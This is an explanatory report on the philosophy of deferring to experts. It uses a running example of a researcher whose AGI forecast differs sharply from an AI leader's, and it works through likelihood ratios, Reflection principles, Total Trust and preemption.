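# Deferring to Experts, and When a Researcher May Hold Beliefs Far from a Leader's

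## What does it mean to defer to an expert?

You defer to an expert when you let their judgement settle or shift your own because it is theirs, and not because you have checked the reasons for it. Everyone does this. A patient takes the pills a doctor recommends, and a driver believes the mechanic about the brakes. Philosophers study deference in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy about how people gain knowledge from one another, and economists study it in game theory. Everyday cases are mostly easy, but cases are harder when the experts disagree or when nobody has a long record on the question.

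It is hard in both ways to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as a human expert. Suppose that a leader in AI research, whose view others in the field treat as the reference point, thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031. A researcher who knows the same field well thinks the chance is 10%. She has to decide how much, if at all, the leader's estimate should change hers.

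Milder versions of this disagreement occur in public. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between two AI forecasters, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. They discussed whether AI would speed up its own development so much that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

People use such estimates to choose careers. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of AI transforming the world sooner, so writing one keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A project that would have its effect at the end of 2031, and is worthless if AGI comes first, keeps 20% of its value on the leader's estimate and 90% on the researcher's. Funders make the same calculation on a larger scale.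 According to Tsvi (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, most of the resources for reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) are based on a presumption that AGI is less than a decade away, and many people hold that presumption mainly because others do. Governments have to decide whether to prepare now or wait until they know more.

### Credence, odds, likelihood ratio and calibration

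A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The odds are that probability divided by the probability that the claim is false. The leader's credence of 80% gives odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the researcher's 10% gives 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1 to 9, so the leader's odds are 36 times the researcher's. For Erdil and Kokotajlo, the factor is only a little over 4 if Kokotajlo's credence is just above 50%, and they agreed that their difference was not huge.

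Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A leader's stated opinion can be evidence too. As Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts*, a reliable person's assertion is itself evidence for what they assert. Suppose the researcher thinks the leader would be three times as likely to announce 80% if AGI really were coming by 2031 as if it were not. Her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a credence of 25%. If she thinks the leader would have announced 80% in either case, the ratio is 1 and her credence should not change. The announcement would need a likelihood ratio of 36 to raise her credence to 80%.

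Calibration is how closely someone's stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 50 claims and 35 come true, she is well calibrated at that level; if only 25 come true, she was overconfident. But calibration alone does not make someone worth listening to. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

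One event also cannot establish anyone's calibration. If AGI arrives by the end of 2031, that outcome will have been 8 times as probable on the leader's number as on the researcher's (0.8 ÷ 0.1). If it does not, the outcome will have been 4.5 times as probable on the researcher's number as on the leader's (0.9 ÷ 0.2). Either result would be some evidence of which of them forecasts better, but it would come too late for anyone who has to choose a project now.

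### Adopting a number, moving towards it, and treating it as evidence

People who say they defer may be doing different things. In the comments under Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a reader writing as aaron_mai distinguished between adopting another person's probability, moving one's own towards it, and treating it as evidence for or against the claim, depending on which way that person leans.

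For the researcher at 10%, the distinction affects only how far she moves, since each procedure raises her estimate. But a colleague at 95% would fall to 80% if he adopted the leader's number, and part of the way there if he moved towards it. If he instead counted the leader's opinion that AGI by 2031 is likely as evidence for the claim, he should become more confident.

Whether the colleague would be making a mistake by going up depends on how each person reached their number. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Anna runs experiments whose results multiply her odds by 9, which brings her to 50%. Ben studies the supply of computer chips, and what he learns multiplies his odds by 3, which brings him to 25%. They then tell each other only their numbers. Adopting Ben's credence would take Anna down to 25%, and moving towards it would leave her somewhere between 25% and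 50%. But if she knows where he started, trusts him to have read his evidence correctly, and knows that it is independent of hers, she should multiply her odds by his factor of 3. That takes her up to 3 to 1, or 75%, even though Ben's number is lower than hers.

The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If Anna and Ben had looked at the same experiments, Ben's 25% would be a sign that one of them had misread the results, and Anna would have reason to lower her own probability. Rules for combining several people's probabilities into one have to assume something about how much their evidence overlaps.

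Adopting a number outright also makes it harder to update later. Another commenter under Clarke's post, Emrik, described someone who discards her own model of a question and adopts a better-informed person's estimate. Her estimate may become more accurate, but she no longer knows what would change it. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 essay, similarly argues that an opinion taken from someone else comes without the detail that produced it, so its new holder cannot update it properly. Suppose the researcher adopts the leader's 80%, and a month later a much larger training run yields disappointing results. She cannot tell whether the 80% depended on such runs going well, so she has to go back and ask the leader.

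The broad usage is more common in discussions of AI forecasts. *Epistemic deference*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good), counts as deference any updating on what others appear to believe, even by someone who ignores their reasons or finds them unpersuasive. This report also uses the broad sense, so a person can defer a little.

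### Better judgement and authority

*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of deferring. In epistemic deferring, you give someone else's view more weight than your own because you think they are better placed to know. In deferring to authority, you go along with a view because of a social contract, even if you don't think it more accurate than your own. For example, an employee may put up a fire alarm because the boss or the law requires it, without having any opinion about fire alarms.

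If the leader in the running example also runs the laboratory, he may tell every team to plan for AGI by 2031. The researcher can plan her experiments accordingly and keep her credence at 10%. Cotton-Barratt thinks large projects need this kind of deference, because people who disagree about the design still have to build the same thing. He worries that people confuse acting on an assumption with believing it, so that the assumption becomes a belief without anyone having argued for it. This can happen especially easily with a boss, who often does know more about what needs doing. He suggests telling the boss that you are doing it one way because you were asked to, and that another way looks better to you.

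His case for epistemic deferring starts from the observation that, for most questions, we can identify someone whose judgement would be better than ours if they also had the facts we have. Deferring is then correct to the extent that two conditions hold:

- we want accurate judgements above all else;
- we are willing to make the investment needed to uncover that better judgement.

Often the conditions hold only in part, so partial deferring may be appropriate. In his example, someone choosing between two jobs prefers one, while friends and family overwhelmingly favour the other. Their opinion might change the person's choice if the preference is slight, but not if it is clear.

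Neither condition holds fully for the researcher. She wants to understand the subject as well as get an accurate number, and Cotton-Barratt thinks deferring suits topics that you do not hope to master. On the second condition, he recommends consulting the judgement the leader would reach if the leader also had the researcher's facts. An 80% quoted in an interview is not that judgement, and to get it she would have to lay out her evidence and hear the leader's response. The starting point also assumes that we can identify who would judge better, which is easy enough with doctors but disputed for forecasts of AGI.

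### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

The researcher's 10% could be either an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored what other people believe and how trustworthy their judgement seems. It can take into account their reasons, as far as you know them, but not the fact that they hold the view. An all-things-considered view takes that fact into account too. *Independent impression*, another entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to a comment by Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's.

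Philosophers have a similar concept. *Six Roles for Inclination* considers someone who judges that a claim is true, learns that most experts disagree, and concludes that the experts are probably right. The claim still seems right to her, and she cannot see what is wrong with her original reasoning. The paper calls this state an inclination and argues that inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

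If 10% is the researcher's independent impression, and she gives the leader's announcement a likelihood ratio of 3 and hears from nobody else, then her all-things-considered view is 25%. She can report both without contradicting herself. But if the 10% already includes the leader's opinion, counted at that same ratio, her impression must have been odds of 1 to 27, a little under 4%. Her impression can be far from the leader's just because she read the evidence differently, but for her all-things-considered view to be that far away, she also has to think that the leader's opinion is weak evidence or that her own evidence is very strong.

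MichaelA tries to keep track of both his own impression and his all-things-considered view, to say which one he is reporting, and to base decisions on the latter. A commenter, xccf, objected to using the all-things-considered view for career decisions. If everyone acts on similar all-things-considered views, too many people may prepare for the single most likely scenario, whereas people acting on their own impressions would spread out. xccf added that people understand their own impressions in more detail and may find them more motivating. MichaelA accepted the points about understanding and motivation but replied that people differ in what they are good at, so two people who trust each other might each do best working on what the other thinks is important. xccf's worry about everyone preparing for the same scenario seems reasonable, but it concerns how a community should divide its work.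 It gives the researcher no reason to think that her own impression is more accurate than her all-things-considered view.

The two are harder to keep apart than to define. Emrik noted that when someone says AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, listeners may believe they were persuaded by the reasons when they were trusting the speaker. The researcher's "independent" 10% may reflect a good deal of deference to people she has forgotten.

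### Experts, peers and leaders

Worsnip contrasts two conceptions of an expert. On the status conception, an expert is anyone the public treats as an authority on a subject. On the reliability conception, an expert must have a reliable record of being right about it. Status is easy to see, but people can have it while being misinformed or biased. We want experts to be reliable, but checking someone's record requires an independent way of finding out the truth, and anyone who has one needs the expert less.

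"Expert" here means someone whose estimates on a question you have reason to expect to be more accurate than your own, which is closer to the reliability conception. Whether someone is an expert therefore depends on the question and on who is asking. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and reliable on the question as you are. Leadership is a kind of status, and the leader in the running example might be an expert for the researcher on how to train large models but only a peer on when AGI will arrive, since the date also depends on investment, chip supply and regulation. But he might also have seen unreleased systems that she has not, which would be a reason to listen to him.

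A leader's public statements may also serve purposes other than accuracy. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His forecast can still be sincere, but a listener has to judge how much of the wording is forecast and how much is encouragement.

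### What an AGI timeline is

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI, under a stated definition, arrives. People often summarise it by its median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The running example gives only one point on each distribution. The leader's median must fall before the end of 2031, but the researcher's could be almost any time after that. If she thinks the chance is the same in every year from 2027 on, provided AGI has not yet arrived, then 10% over five years means about 2.1% a year and a median around 2060. If she expects the yearly chance to rise, her median is earlier. Ord objects to summarising a timeline in one number for this sort of reason. His own median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

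Two people may also give different dates because they are predicting different things. For Hassabis, AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has instead talked about AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks.

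Definitions like these can produce the whole gap between 80% and 10%. Suppose the leader meant a system that could do most office work, and the researcher meant one that could also pass Hassabis's test. She might agree that there is an 80% chance of the leader's system by the end of 2031. She might also think that, if it does arrive by then, there is a 1 in 8 chance that a system that also passes the test will too. Her credence in AGI, as she defines it, would be 0.8 × 0.125, or 10%. They would disagree only about how to use the word "AGI." In the running example they share a definition, so one of them must be further from the truth about 2031 than the other.

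## Can you trust someone's probabilities without adopting them?

Suppose the researcher decides that the leader is a better judge than she is of when AGI will arrive. Many philosophers have accepted principles that would then require her to adopt his probability of 80%, at least if she has no relevant evidence that he lacks. But those principles fail when experts doubt themselves, and the most promising replacement lets her trust the leader on a question and still give a different number.

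### The simple expert principle

The usual starting point is a rule about conditional credence, the credence you would have in a claim if you learned one piece of information and nothing else:

P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x

Here P is your own credence, A is any claim, and the vertical bar means "given that". If all you learn is that the expert is 70% confident of rain, you should be 70% confident of rain.

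The rule has several sources, which differ over what counts as the expert. Haim Gaifman studied it in a general form in 1988. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis treats chance as the expert. In one of his examples, a tritium atom has a chance of about 5.5% of decaying within a year. Someone who knows that chance, and nothing else relevant, should be 5.5% confident that the atom will decay by then. Lewis called this the Principal Principle. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed treating your future self as an expert, so that if you are sure you will be 70% confident of something tomorrow, you should be 70% confident of it today. He called his rule Reflection, and philosophers now often use that name for the whole family of rules.

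### Database experts and analyst experts

Ned Hall distinguished two reasons to defer to someone in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A database expert has more evidence than you do, while an analyst expert is better than you at judging what a body of evidence supports. If you forget nothing overnight, your future self is a database expert, because tomorrow you will know everything you know now and a little more. A radiologist looking at your scan is more of an analyst expert, because you can both see the picture but only she can tell what it means.

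The simple rule suits a database expert who already has all of your evidence. It fails when you know something relevant that the expert doesn't. Suppose a detector registers the decay of the tritium atom in March. The chance in January was still 5.5%, but your confidence that the atom decayed should now be much higher. Forgetting creates the same problem for van Fraassen's version. You know which hotel room you are in tonight. You will probably have forgotten it in ten years, but that is no reason to doubt the room number now.

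The repair is to ask what the expert would think if they also had your extra evidence. If F stands for the facts that you have and the expert lacks, the rule becomes:

P(A | F, and the expert's credence in A given F is x) = x

Hall thinks chance is an analyst expert and that we should defer to it as one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains his view, the chance of an outcome given your current information is a better guide than any alternative, so you should not simply copy the chances. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, gives similar advice about people. If you defer completely to how an advisor judges evidence, you treat her as a guru. Roughly, you believe what you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence.

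So the researcher could treat the leader as a guru and still not say 80%. Suppose she has seen unpublished results from her own laboratory, and she expects he would consider them four times as likely if AGI is not coming by the end of 2031 as if it is. His 80% is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1. The results would reduce those odds to 1 to 1, so she should say 50%. To reach 10% in this way, she would need results that he would consider 36 times as likely if AGI is not coming by then, and one laboratory's experiments are unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

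The likelihood ratio in this calculation has to be the leader's. If she defers to his judgement of evidence, she can't give her results a factor of 36 when she expects that he would give them a factor of 2. With his factor, she ends up at 2 to 1, or 67%. She also has to count only evidence that he lacks. If he has read a paper and found it unimpressive, it is not extra evidence, even if she finds it damning.

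### Experts who doubt themselves

The simple rule can fail even when the expert has all of your evidence. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that it fails for modest experts, meaning those who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to.

Take two forecasters, Vera and Tom. One of them is the better judge, and nobody is certain which. Call whoever it is "the expert". All three of you know one another's numbers, which are these:

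| | Credence that Vera is the better judge | Credence that Tom is the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 90% | 10% |
| Tom | 20% | 80% |
| You | 50% | 50% |

Suppose you learn that the expert, whoever that is, is 90% confident that Vera is the better judge. Only Vera has that credence, so the expert must be Vera, and you should be certain that she is the better judge. But the simple rule requires you to be only 90% confident, so you can't follow it without contradicting yourself.

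The error can be larger than ten percentage points. In an example from Dorst's *Evidence*, you are on a panel with Imani. She is certain that she is the expert, while you are 50–50 between her and yourself. If you learn that the expert is 50% confident that the expert is Imani, you can infer that you are the expert, so your credence that it is Imani should fall to zero. The simple rule would have kept it at 50%. Dorst shows that the problem is general, because anyone who follows the rule has to be certain that the expert has no self-doubt. When you learn what the expert thinks, you may also learn who the expert is, which the expert did not know when forming that opinion.

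Dorst has a good argument that real experts should often doubt themselves. He imagines you and a colleague, Disa, judging which of two spoons is longer, when you know that you both have the same evidence. You are 70% confident that it is the top one, and then you find out that she is less confident. If you had been certain that the evidence supported 70%, you would have concluded that she had misjudged it, and you would have learned nothing about the spoons from her opinion. Most philosophers who write about disagreement think that you should become less confident. That makes sense only if you were modest, meaning unsure what your evidence supported. The same goes for a leader in AI who takes his colleagues' disagreement seriously. A theory of deference that doesn't work for modest experts therefore leaves out many of the people most worth listening to.

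### New Reflection and the anti-expert

Elga's repair for modest experts, New Reflection, resembles the repair for missing evidence. If Q is a full set of credences that the expert might have, the rule is:

P(A | the expert's credences are Q) = Q(A | the expert's credences are Q)

When you suppose that Vera is the expert, you adopt the opinions she would have if she learned that she was the expert. She would then be 100% confident that she was the better judge, as you are under that supposition, so the contradiction disappears. Hall and Lewis had made the same change to the Principal Principle in 1994, because on Lewis's theory of chance there can be some chance that the chances differ from what they actually are.

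Dorst and colleagues agree that deference requires New Reflection, but they argue that it doesn't require enough. Their counterexample works well with a different Vera and Tom, who admire each other. Each is 80% confident that the other is the better judge:

| | Credence that Vera is the better judge | Credence that Tom is the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 20% | 80% |
| Tom | 80% | 20% |
| You | 50% | 50% |

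Whichever of them is the better judge gives only 20% probability to being the better judge. This makes the expert an anti-expert on this question, someone whose confidence in a claim is higher when the claim is false. Yet you satisfy New Reflection, because if Vera learned that she was the expert, she would be certain of it, and so are you on the same supposition. The rule constrains how you treat the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert, but it puts almost no constraint on how you treat the opinions the expert actually has.

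A bet shows that you aren't deferring to this expert in any useful sense. Suppose you win $1 if you name the better judge and lose $1 if you don't. If you think Vera and Tom are equally likely to be the better judge and choose for yourself, you expect to break even. If you let the expert choose, you are certain to lose, because the better judge, whether Vera or Tom, will name the other.

You might object that the example is contrived, and may be impossible for some kinds of expert, such as objective chance. Dorst and colleagues accept that it might be explained away like this. But they reply that a complete theory of deference should itself rule out deferring to someone whose opinions you expect to be wrong in this way, and New Reflection doesn't.

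### Total Trust

Their own proposal replaces exact numbers with thresholds. It applies to quantities as well as claims: the inches of rain next week, the year in which AGI arrives, or the profit on a bet. Your estimate of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by how probable you think each one is. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity X and every threshold t:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

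where E is your own estimate. If you learn that the forecaster expects at least two inches of rain, you should expect at least two inches as well. The same condition follows for "at most". Claims count as quantities too, with the value 1 if true and 0 if false, so that your estimate of a claim is just your credence in it. If you learn that the expert is at least 80% confident of something, you should be at least 80% confident of it.

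Thresholds avoid the contradiction. Suppose you learn that the expert is at least 90% confident that Vera is the better judge. The expert may not have known they were so confident, but finding out should, if anything, make them more confident still. You can therefore be at least 90% confident too, without knowing how much the expert's confidence would rise. In the first table, learning this takes you to 100%, which meets the 90% threshold. In the second table, if you learn that the expert is at least 80% confident in Vera, you can infer that the expert is Tom. Your credence in Vera then drops to zero, so Total Trust correctly rules this expert out.

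Your credence doesn't even have to equal the average you expect for the expert's. In the first table, you think the expert's credence in Vera is equally likely to be 90% or 20%, so you expect it to be 55% on average, but your own credence is 50%.

Dorst and colleagues also worked out which self-doubting experts can deserve this trust. Each candidate's opinions must be a weighted average of what that candidate would think on learning that they were the expert and what the other people they consider possible experts think. In the first table, Vera's 90% is an average of the 100% she would have if she knew she was the expert and Tom's 20%, with seven-eighths of the weight on the 100%. The Vera who admires Tom fails this test because her 20% can't be an average of the 100% she would have if she knew and Tom's 80%. Your own opinions must also be an average of the candidates' opinions, so you can't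 trust an expert while holding a credence outside the range of credences you think the expert might have.

### Letting the expert decide, and expecting the expert to be more accurate

Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if, for any decision, you would be at least as happy to have it made using the expert's probabilities as using your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert decides using your preferences and their own probabilities, so the only question is whose probabilities are better.

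An example shows why a failure of trust would make you want to keep the decision. Suppose that, on learning that the leader was at least 80% confident of AGI by the end of 2031, the researcher would go up only to 60%. She thinks that if he isn't at least 80% confident, he is below 70%. Someone offers her $70 in cash or a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives in time. If she lets the leader choose, he takes the ticket whenever he is at 80% or more, and in those cases she values it at only $60. Otherwise he takes the cash, which she could have taken herself. By her own estimate, then, letting him choose can only lose her money. Whenever Total Trust fails, someone can construct a choice like this one.

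The proof in the other direction is harder, and it needs the condition to cover all quantities. Dorst had earlier conjectured that a version covering only claims, including claims conditional on other claims, would be enough, but he and his co-authors found a counterexample with the help of a computer search. In it, you give three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so you expect to lose 0.26 on it. The expert might have any of three sets of credences, and the bet has an expected profit of at least 0.3 on each of them. You trust this expert about each claim taken separately, but you would not let the expert decide whether to take the bet.

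A third way to state the same condition is in terms of accuracy. You totally trust an expert if and only if you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if each person expects to do best on it by reporting their real estimate. The best known is the Brier score, which for a single claim is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false).

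The condition is strict because it must hold for *every* such measure. In one of the paper's examples, an expert beats you on the Brier score, but you shouldn't totally trust them. You are 40% confident of a claim. You think there is a 50% chance that the expert will be 90% confident of it, in which case it will be true 80% of the time. Otherwise the expert will be 40% confident, and the claim will be false. You expect a squared error of 0.24 for yourself and only 0.165 for the expert. Now suppose someone offers you a ticket for $85 that pays $100 if the claim is true. You would refuse, but the expert would buy it when 90% confident, and you think it is worth only $80 in those cases. Someone with a better average score than yours may therefore still be the wrong person to decide on some bets, and people who compare forecasters usually look only at an average score.

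### Why you should let an overconfident forecaster decide

This expert's weakness was overconfidence at 90%. It would be natural to conclude that you can never totally trust someone you know to be overconfident. *Local Trust*, a 2025 essay based on the same paper, has an example in which you can. A weather forecaster, Alice, always gives one of four probabilities for rain tomorrow, and you expect the following:

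| Alice's credence in rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Your credence in rain is 40% before you hear from her. If you learn that she said exactly 75%, your credence should be 70%, so you do not follow Reflection. If you learn only that she is *at least* 75% confident, your credence should be exactly 75%, because the days when she is certain offset her overconfidence at 75%.

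Suppose a ticket costs $72 and pays $100 if it rains. On your own you would refuse it and make nothing. Alice would buy it whenever she was at 75% or 100%. On the 75% days you expect her to lose $2, because the ticket is worth only $70, but on the days when she is certain you gain $28. Weighting these by how often they happen, you expect to make $1.20 by letting her decide. You can let her decide whatever the price. At any price up to $75, the tickets she buys when she is at 75% or more at least break even on average, and above $75 she buys only when she is certain. When she is at 25% or less, it rains only one time in six, so you don't lose anything on average when she refuses a ticket that costs more than $25.

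Hearing her forecast and then deciding for yourself would be better still. You would refuse the $72 ticket if she said 75%, buy it if she said 100%, and expect to make about $1.87. You consider Alice's credence better than the one you had before hearing it, but worse than the one you form afterwards. So you can regard someone as more accurate than you in every respect on a question and still have something to add, although philosophers who think an authority's judgement should replace your own reasons would not want you to add it. Your trust in Alice also applies only before you hear her number. Once she has said 75% and you have settled on 70%, you would no longer want her to decide whether to buy the ticket.

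You may also end up more confident than the expert. In a comment under the essay, its author imagines that you start with a 50% probability of rain and that Alice will say either 60% or 40%. If she says 60%, you become certain that it will rain, and if she says 40%, certain that it won't. You would let her bet for you, even though you think she is massively underconfident.

The essay's title refers to trusting someone only about certain questions. Alice may be worth listening to about rain but not about share prices ten years from now. If you trust an expert about everything and she has no self-doubt, Total Trust and Reflection are equivalent. If you trust her only on some questions, they can differ, even when she is certain of her own expertise. Kenny2, a commenter who is a professor of logic and philosophy of science, couldn't see what was local about the example, since you seemed to defer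 to Alice on everything. The reply was that trusting her about rain constrains only how you react to her credence in rain being above or below some value. It doesn't require you to trust her about how good her own forecasts are, which you know more about than she does.

### How far below 80% can the researcher stay?

The researcher may therefore trust the leader about AGI by 2031, hear him say 80%, and give a lower number. But Total Trust limits how much lower. Before he spoke, she must have thought AGI by 2031 was at least 80% likely if he gave 80% or more. If she goes below 80% when he says exactly 80%, the cases where he gives a higher number must bring her average up to at least 80%, as Alice's 100% days did.

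Let k be how many times more probable she thought it that he would give a number above 80% than that he would give 80% itself. The most favourable assumption for her is that AGI would arrive in time in all of the cases where he went higher. Then the lowest credence r she can have on hearing 80% comes from the average over both groups:

(r + k) ÷ (1 + k) ≥ 0.8, which gives r ≥ 0.8 − 0.2k

If she was sure that he would never go above 80%, then k is zero and she has to say at least 80%. If she thought he was a fifth as likely to say a higher number as to say 80%, which is the ratio of Alice's 100% days to her 75% days, she can go as low as 76%. If she thought the two were equally likely, she can go as low as 60%. To stay at 10%, she must have thought that he was 3.5 times as likely to go above 80% as to say 80%, and that he would be right every time he did. It would be strange for her to believe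 that about him while treating his 80% as 10%.

She can also fail the range condition before he says anything new. Leaders in AI tend to repeat their views, and she may have been sure for years that his credence would be above 50%. If so, her own credence of 10% was already outside the range she thought he might have, so she did not totally trust him on this question.

So if she stays near 10%, she either has strong evidence that he lacks or does not trust him in the full sense about AGI by 2031. Neither is unreasonable in itself. She might let him decide which training run to fund but not how to bet on the date. She can also count his opinion as evidence without being willing to let him decide. With the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example, his announcement of 80% raises her probability from 10% to 25%. That would still be too low for someone who totally trusted him, unless she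 had thought he was at least 2.75 times as likely to announce a figure above 80% as to announce exactly 80%.

### What the theory leaves out

Total Trust describes complete deference on the questions it covers. It gives no rule for how far to move your probabilities towards those of someone you would not let decide for you, and most of the people the researcher hears from are in that position. The local theory is also unfinished. Dorst and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that you totally trust someone about a question exactly when you would let them make every decision that depends on it. The theory also assumes that the expert decides with your preferences, so it does not cover a leader who would choose differently because he has a company to fund.

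The larger gap is that the theory gives no way to find out whether someone meets the condition. The example of Alice starts from a table of how often you expect it to rain after each of her forecasts. The essay's author says explicitly that trust depends on how you would react to her credences, not on whether she is in fact calibrated. A devoted follower who is sure that a charlatan is always right totally trusts him, and would let him make every decision. The follower's reasoning doesn't violate the theory, because his mistake is in the expectations he started with. Anyone can check their expectations of a weather forecaster against a few hundred days of weather. The researcher has no such record for the leader's forecasts of AGI, so she has to base her expectations on other evidence about his judgement.

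## Does an expert's judgement replace your own reasons?

In the weather example, you expected to make more money by correcting Alice's forecast than by following it. Some philosophers think you should not try this with a real authority. Their view, called preemption, is that an authority's judgement replaces your own reasons, so you should not weigh the two together. Their main argument is that people who adjust a better judge's answers usually make them worse. This argument is fairly good for yes-or-no answers but weaker for probabilities, and its strength depends heavily on how much better the authority's judgement is than yours.

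### From red lights to beliefs

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of a preemptive reason, which replaces your other reasons instead of being added to them, to explain political authority. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in a 2012 book. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, criticises this view and explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She may also be in a hurry and worried about a fine, but although she still has these reasons, she doesn't use them or weigh them against the law.

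The red light is a case of what Cotton-Barratt calls deferring to authority, since the driver has to stop but needn't believe anything. Zagzebski thinks belief can work the same way. In her view, you may treat someone as an authority if you judge, using your faculties as well as you can, that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, she allows that an authority could even be an object or a strategy.

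### The track-record argument

Raz's argument for preemption goes roughly like this:

1. On some range of questions, the authority makes fewer mistakes than you do.
2. Suppose you make up your own mind first, and then give the authority's answer some extra weight.
3. Where the extra weight brings you round to the authority's answer, you make mistakes as rarely as the authority does.
4. Where your own answer still wins, you make mistakes as often as you did before.
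5. So you can only match the authority's record by following the authority every time.

To see how this works, suppose an authority answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 70% correctly. Suppose also that you are no more likely to be wrong when the authority is wrong. Out of 100 questions, you would expect:

| | Authority right | Authority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
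| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

You get 90 right if you always follow the authority and 70 if you never do. If you keep your own answer in a random half of the 34 disagreements, you get 80.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats do better than people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. People predict green about 75% of the time, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time if they can't tell which flashes will be red. Rats predict green every time and are right 75% of the time.

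Lackey has two good replies. First, the argument doesn't support preemption over other views. You could keep weighing your own reasons but give the authority's word so much weight that it always outweighs them, and you would also get 90 right. Second, some policies do better than always following the authority, such as following the authority except when you are certain that it is wrong. Suppose you are certain in 8 of the 34 disagreements. If you are right in 6 of those, the policy gets you 94, but if you are right in only 2, it gets you 86. The policy does better only if you are right in more than half of the cases where you overrule the authority. You are right in only about a fifth of all disagreements, so your certainty has to be much more reliable than your ordinary opinion.

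A defender of preemption can answer that if you can pick out those cases, you are the better judge of them, so the other person was never your authority on them. This reply saves the principle by applying it to single claims rather than whole fields. But it also makes the principle less useful, because you must already know which claims the authority judges better than you.

### What the argument misses about probabilities

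Raz's argument counts only right and wrong answers, but your own opinion can affect how confident you should be, even when you should never overrule the authority. Suppose that the true answer is "yes" as often as "no", and that each of you is equally reliable whichever answer is true. The authority says "yes". If you hadn't thought about the question, you should be 90% confident that it's right. If you would have said "no", you should be 79% confident, because the authority is right in 27 of the 34 cases where you disagree. If you would have said "yes" as well, you should be 95% confident, because the authority is right in 63 of the 66 cases where you agree.

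You would give the authority's answer every time, but your probabilities would be more accurate. Your expected error, measured by the Brier score, would fall from 0.090 to about 0.084.

Restating the argument in terms of expected accuracy shows which premise fails. The first premise, that you can expect to be exactly as accurate as the authority if you adopt the authority's credence, is hard to dispute. The second is that you can expect to be less accurate with any other credence. This is false in the example, because you disagree in 70% of the cases where the authority is wrong and in only 30% of the cases where the authority is right, so your disagreement is evidence that the authority is wrong.

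Preemption would be correct if you disagreed with the authority equally often when it was right and when it was wrong. Suppose you disagreed 25% of the time in each case. You would still be right 70% of the time overall, but your disagreement would not be evidence that the authority was wrong, so you should stay 90% confident in its answer. This could happen if you had learned from the same textbooks as the authority and made many of the same mistakes. To decide whether to use your own judgement, you therefore need to know how often you are right when the authority is wrong, as well as your overall accuracy.

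In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz give a related formal argument. They combine a version of preemption defended by Thomas Grundmann and others with assumptions from reliabilism (roughly, the view that a belief is justified if the method behind it tends to produce true beliefs), and derive that preemption is false.

Elga's advice about gurus covers another exception to the second premise, where you have evidence the authority doesn't have. Defenders of preemption can accept this exception with little change to their view. Laypeople rarely have such evidence, and when they do, they often can't tell what an expert would conclude from it. A glove that seems to a neighbour to clear the suspect may fit the police's theory. Someone who follows Elga's advice also still relies on the guru's assessment of the evidence rather than her own.

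### Preemption as a defeater

The best defence of preemption explains why your own reasons should stop counting. A defeater is a reason that takes away the justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater does so by supporting the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater does so by showing that your evidence doesn't properly support the belief. In an example from Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, Fred sees some widgets that look red, and then a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer use how they look as evidence.

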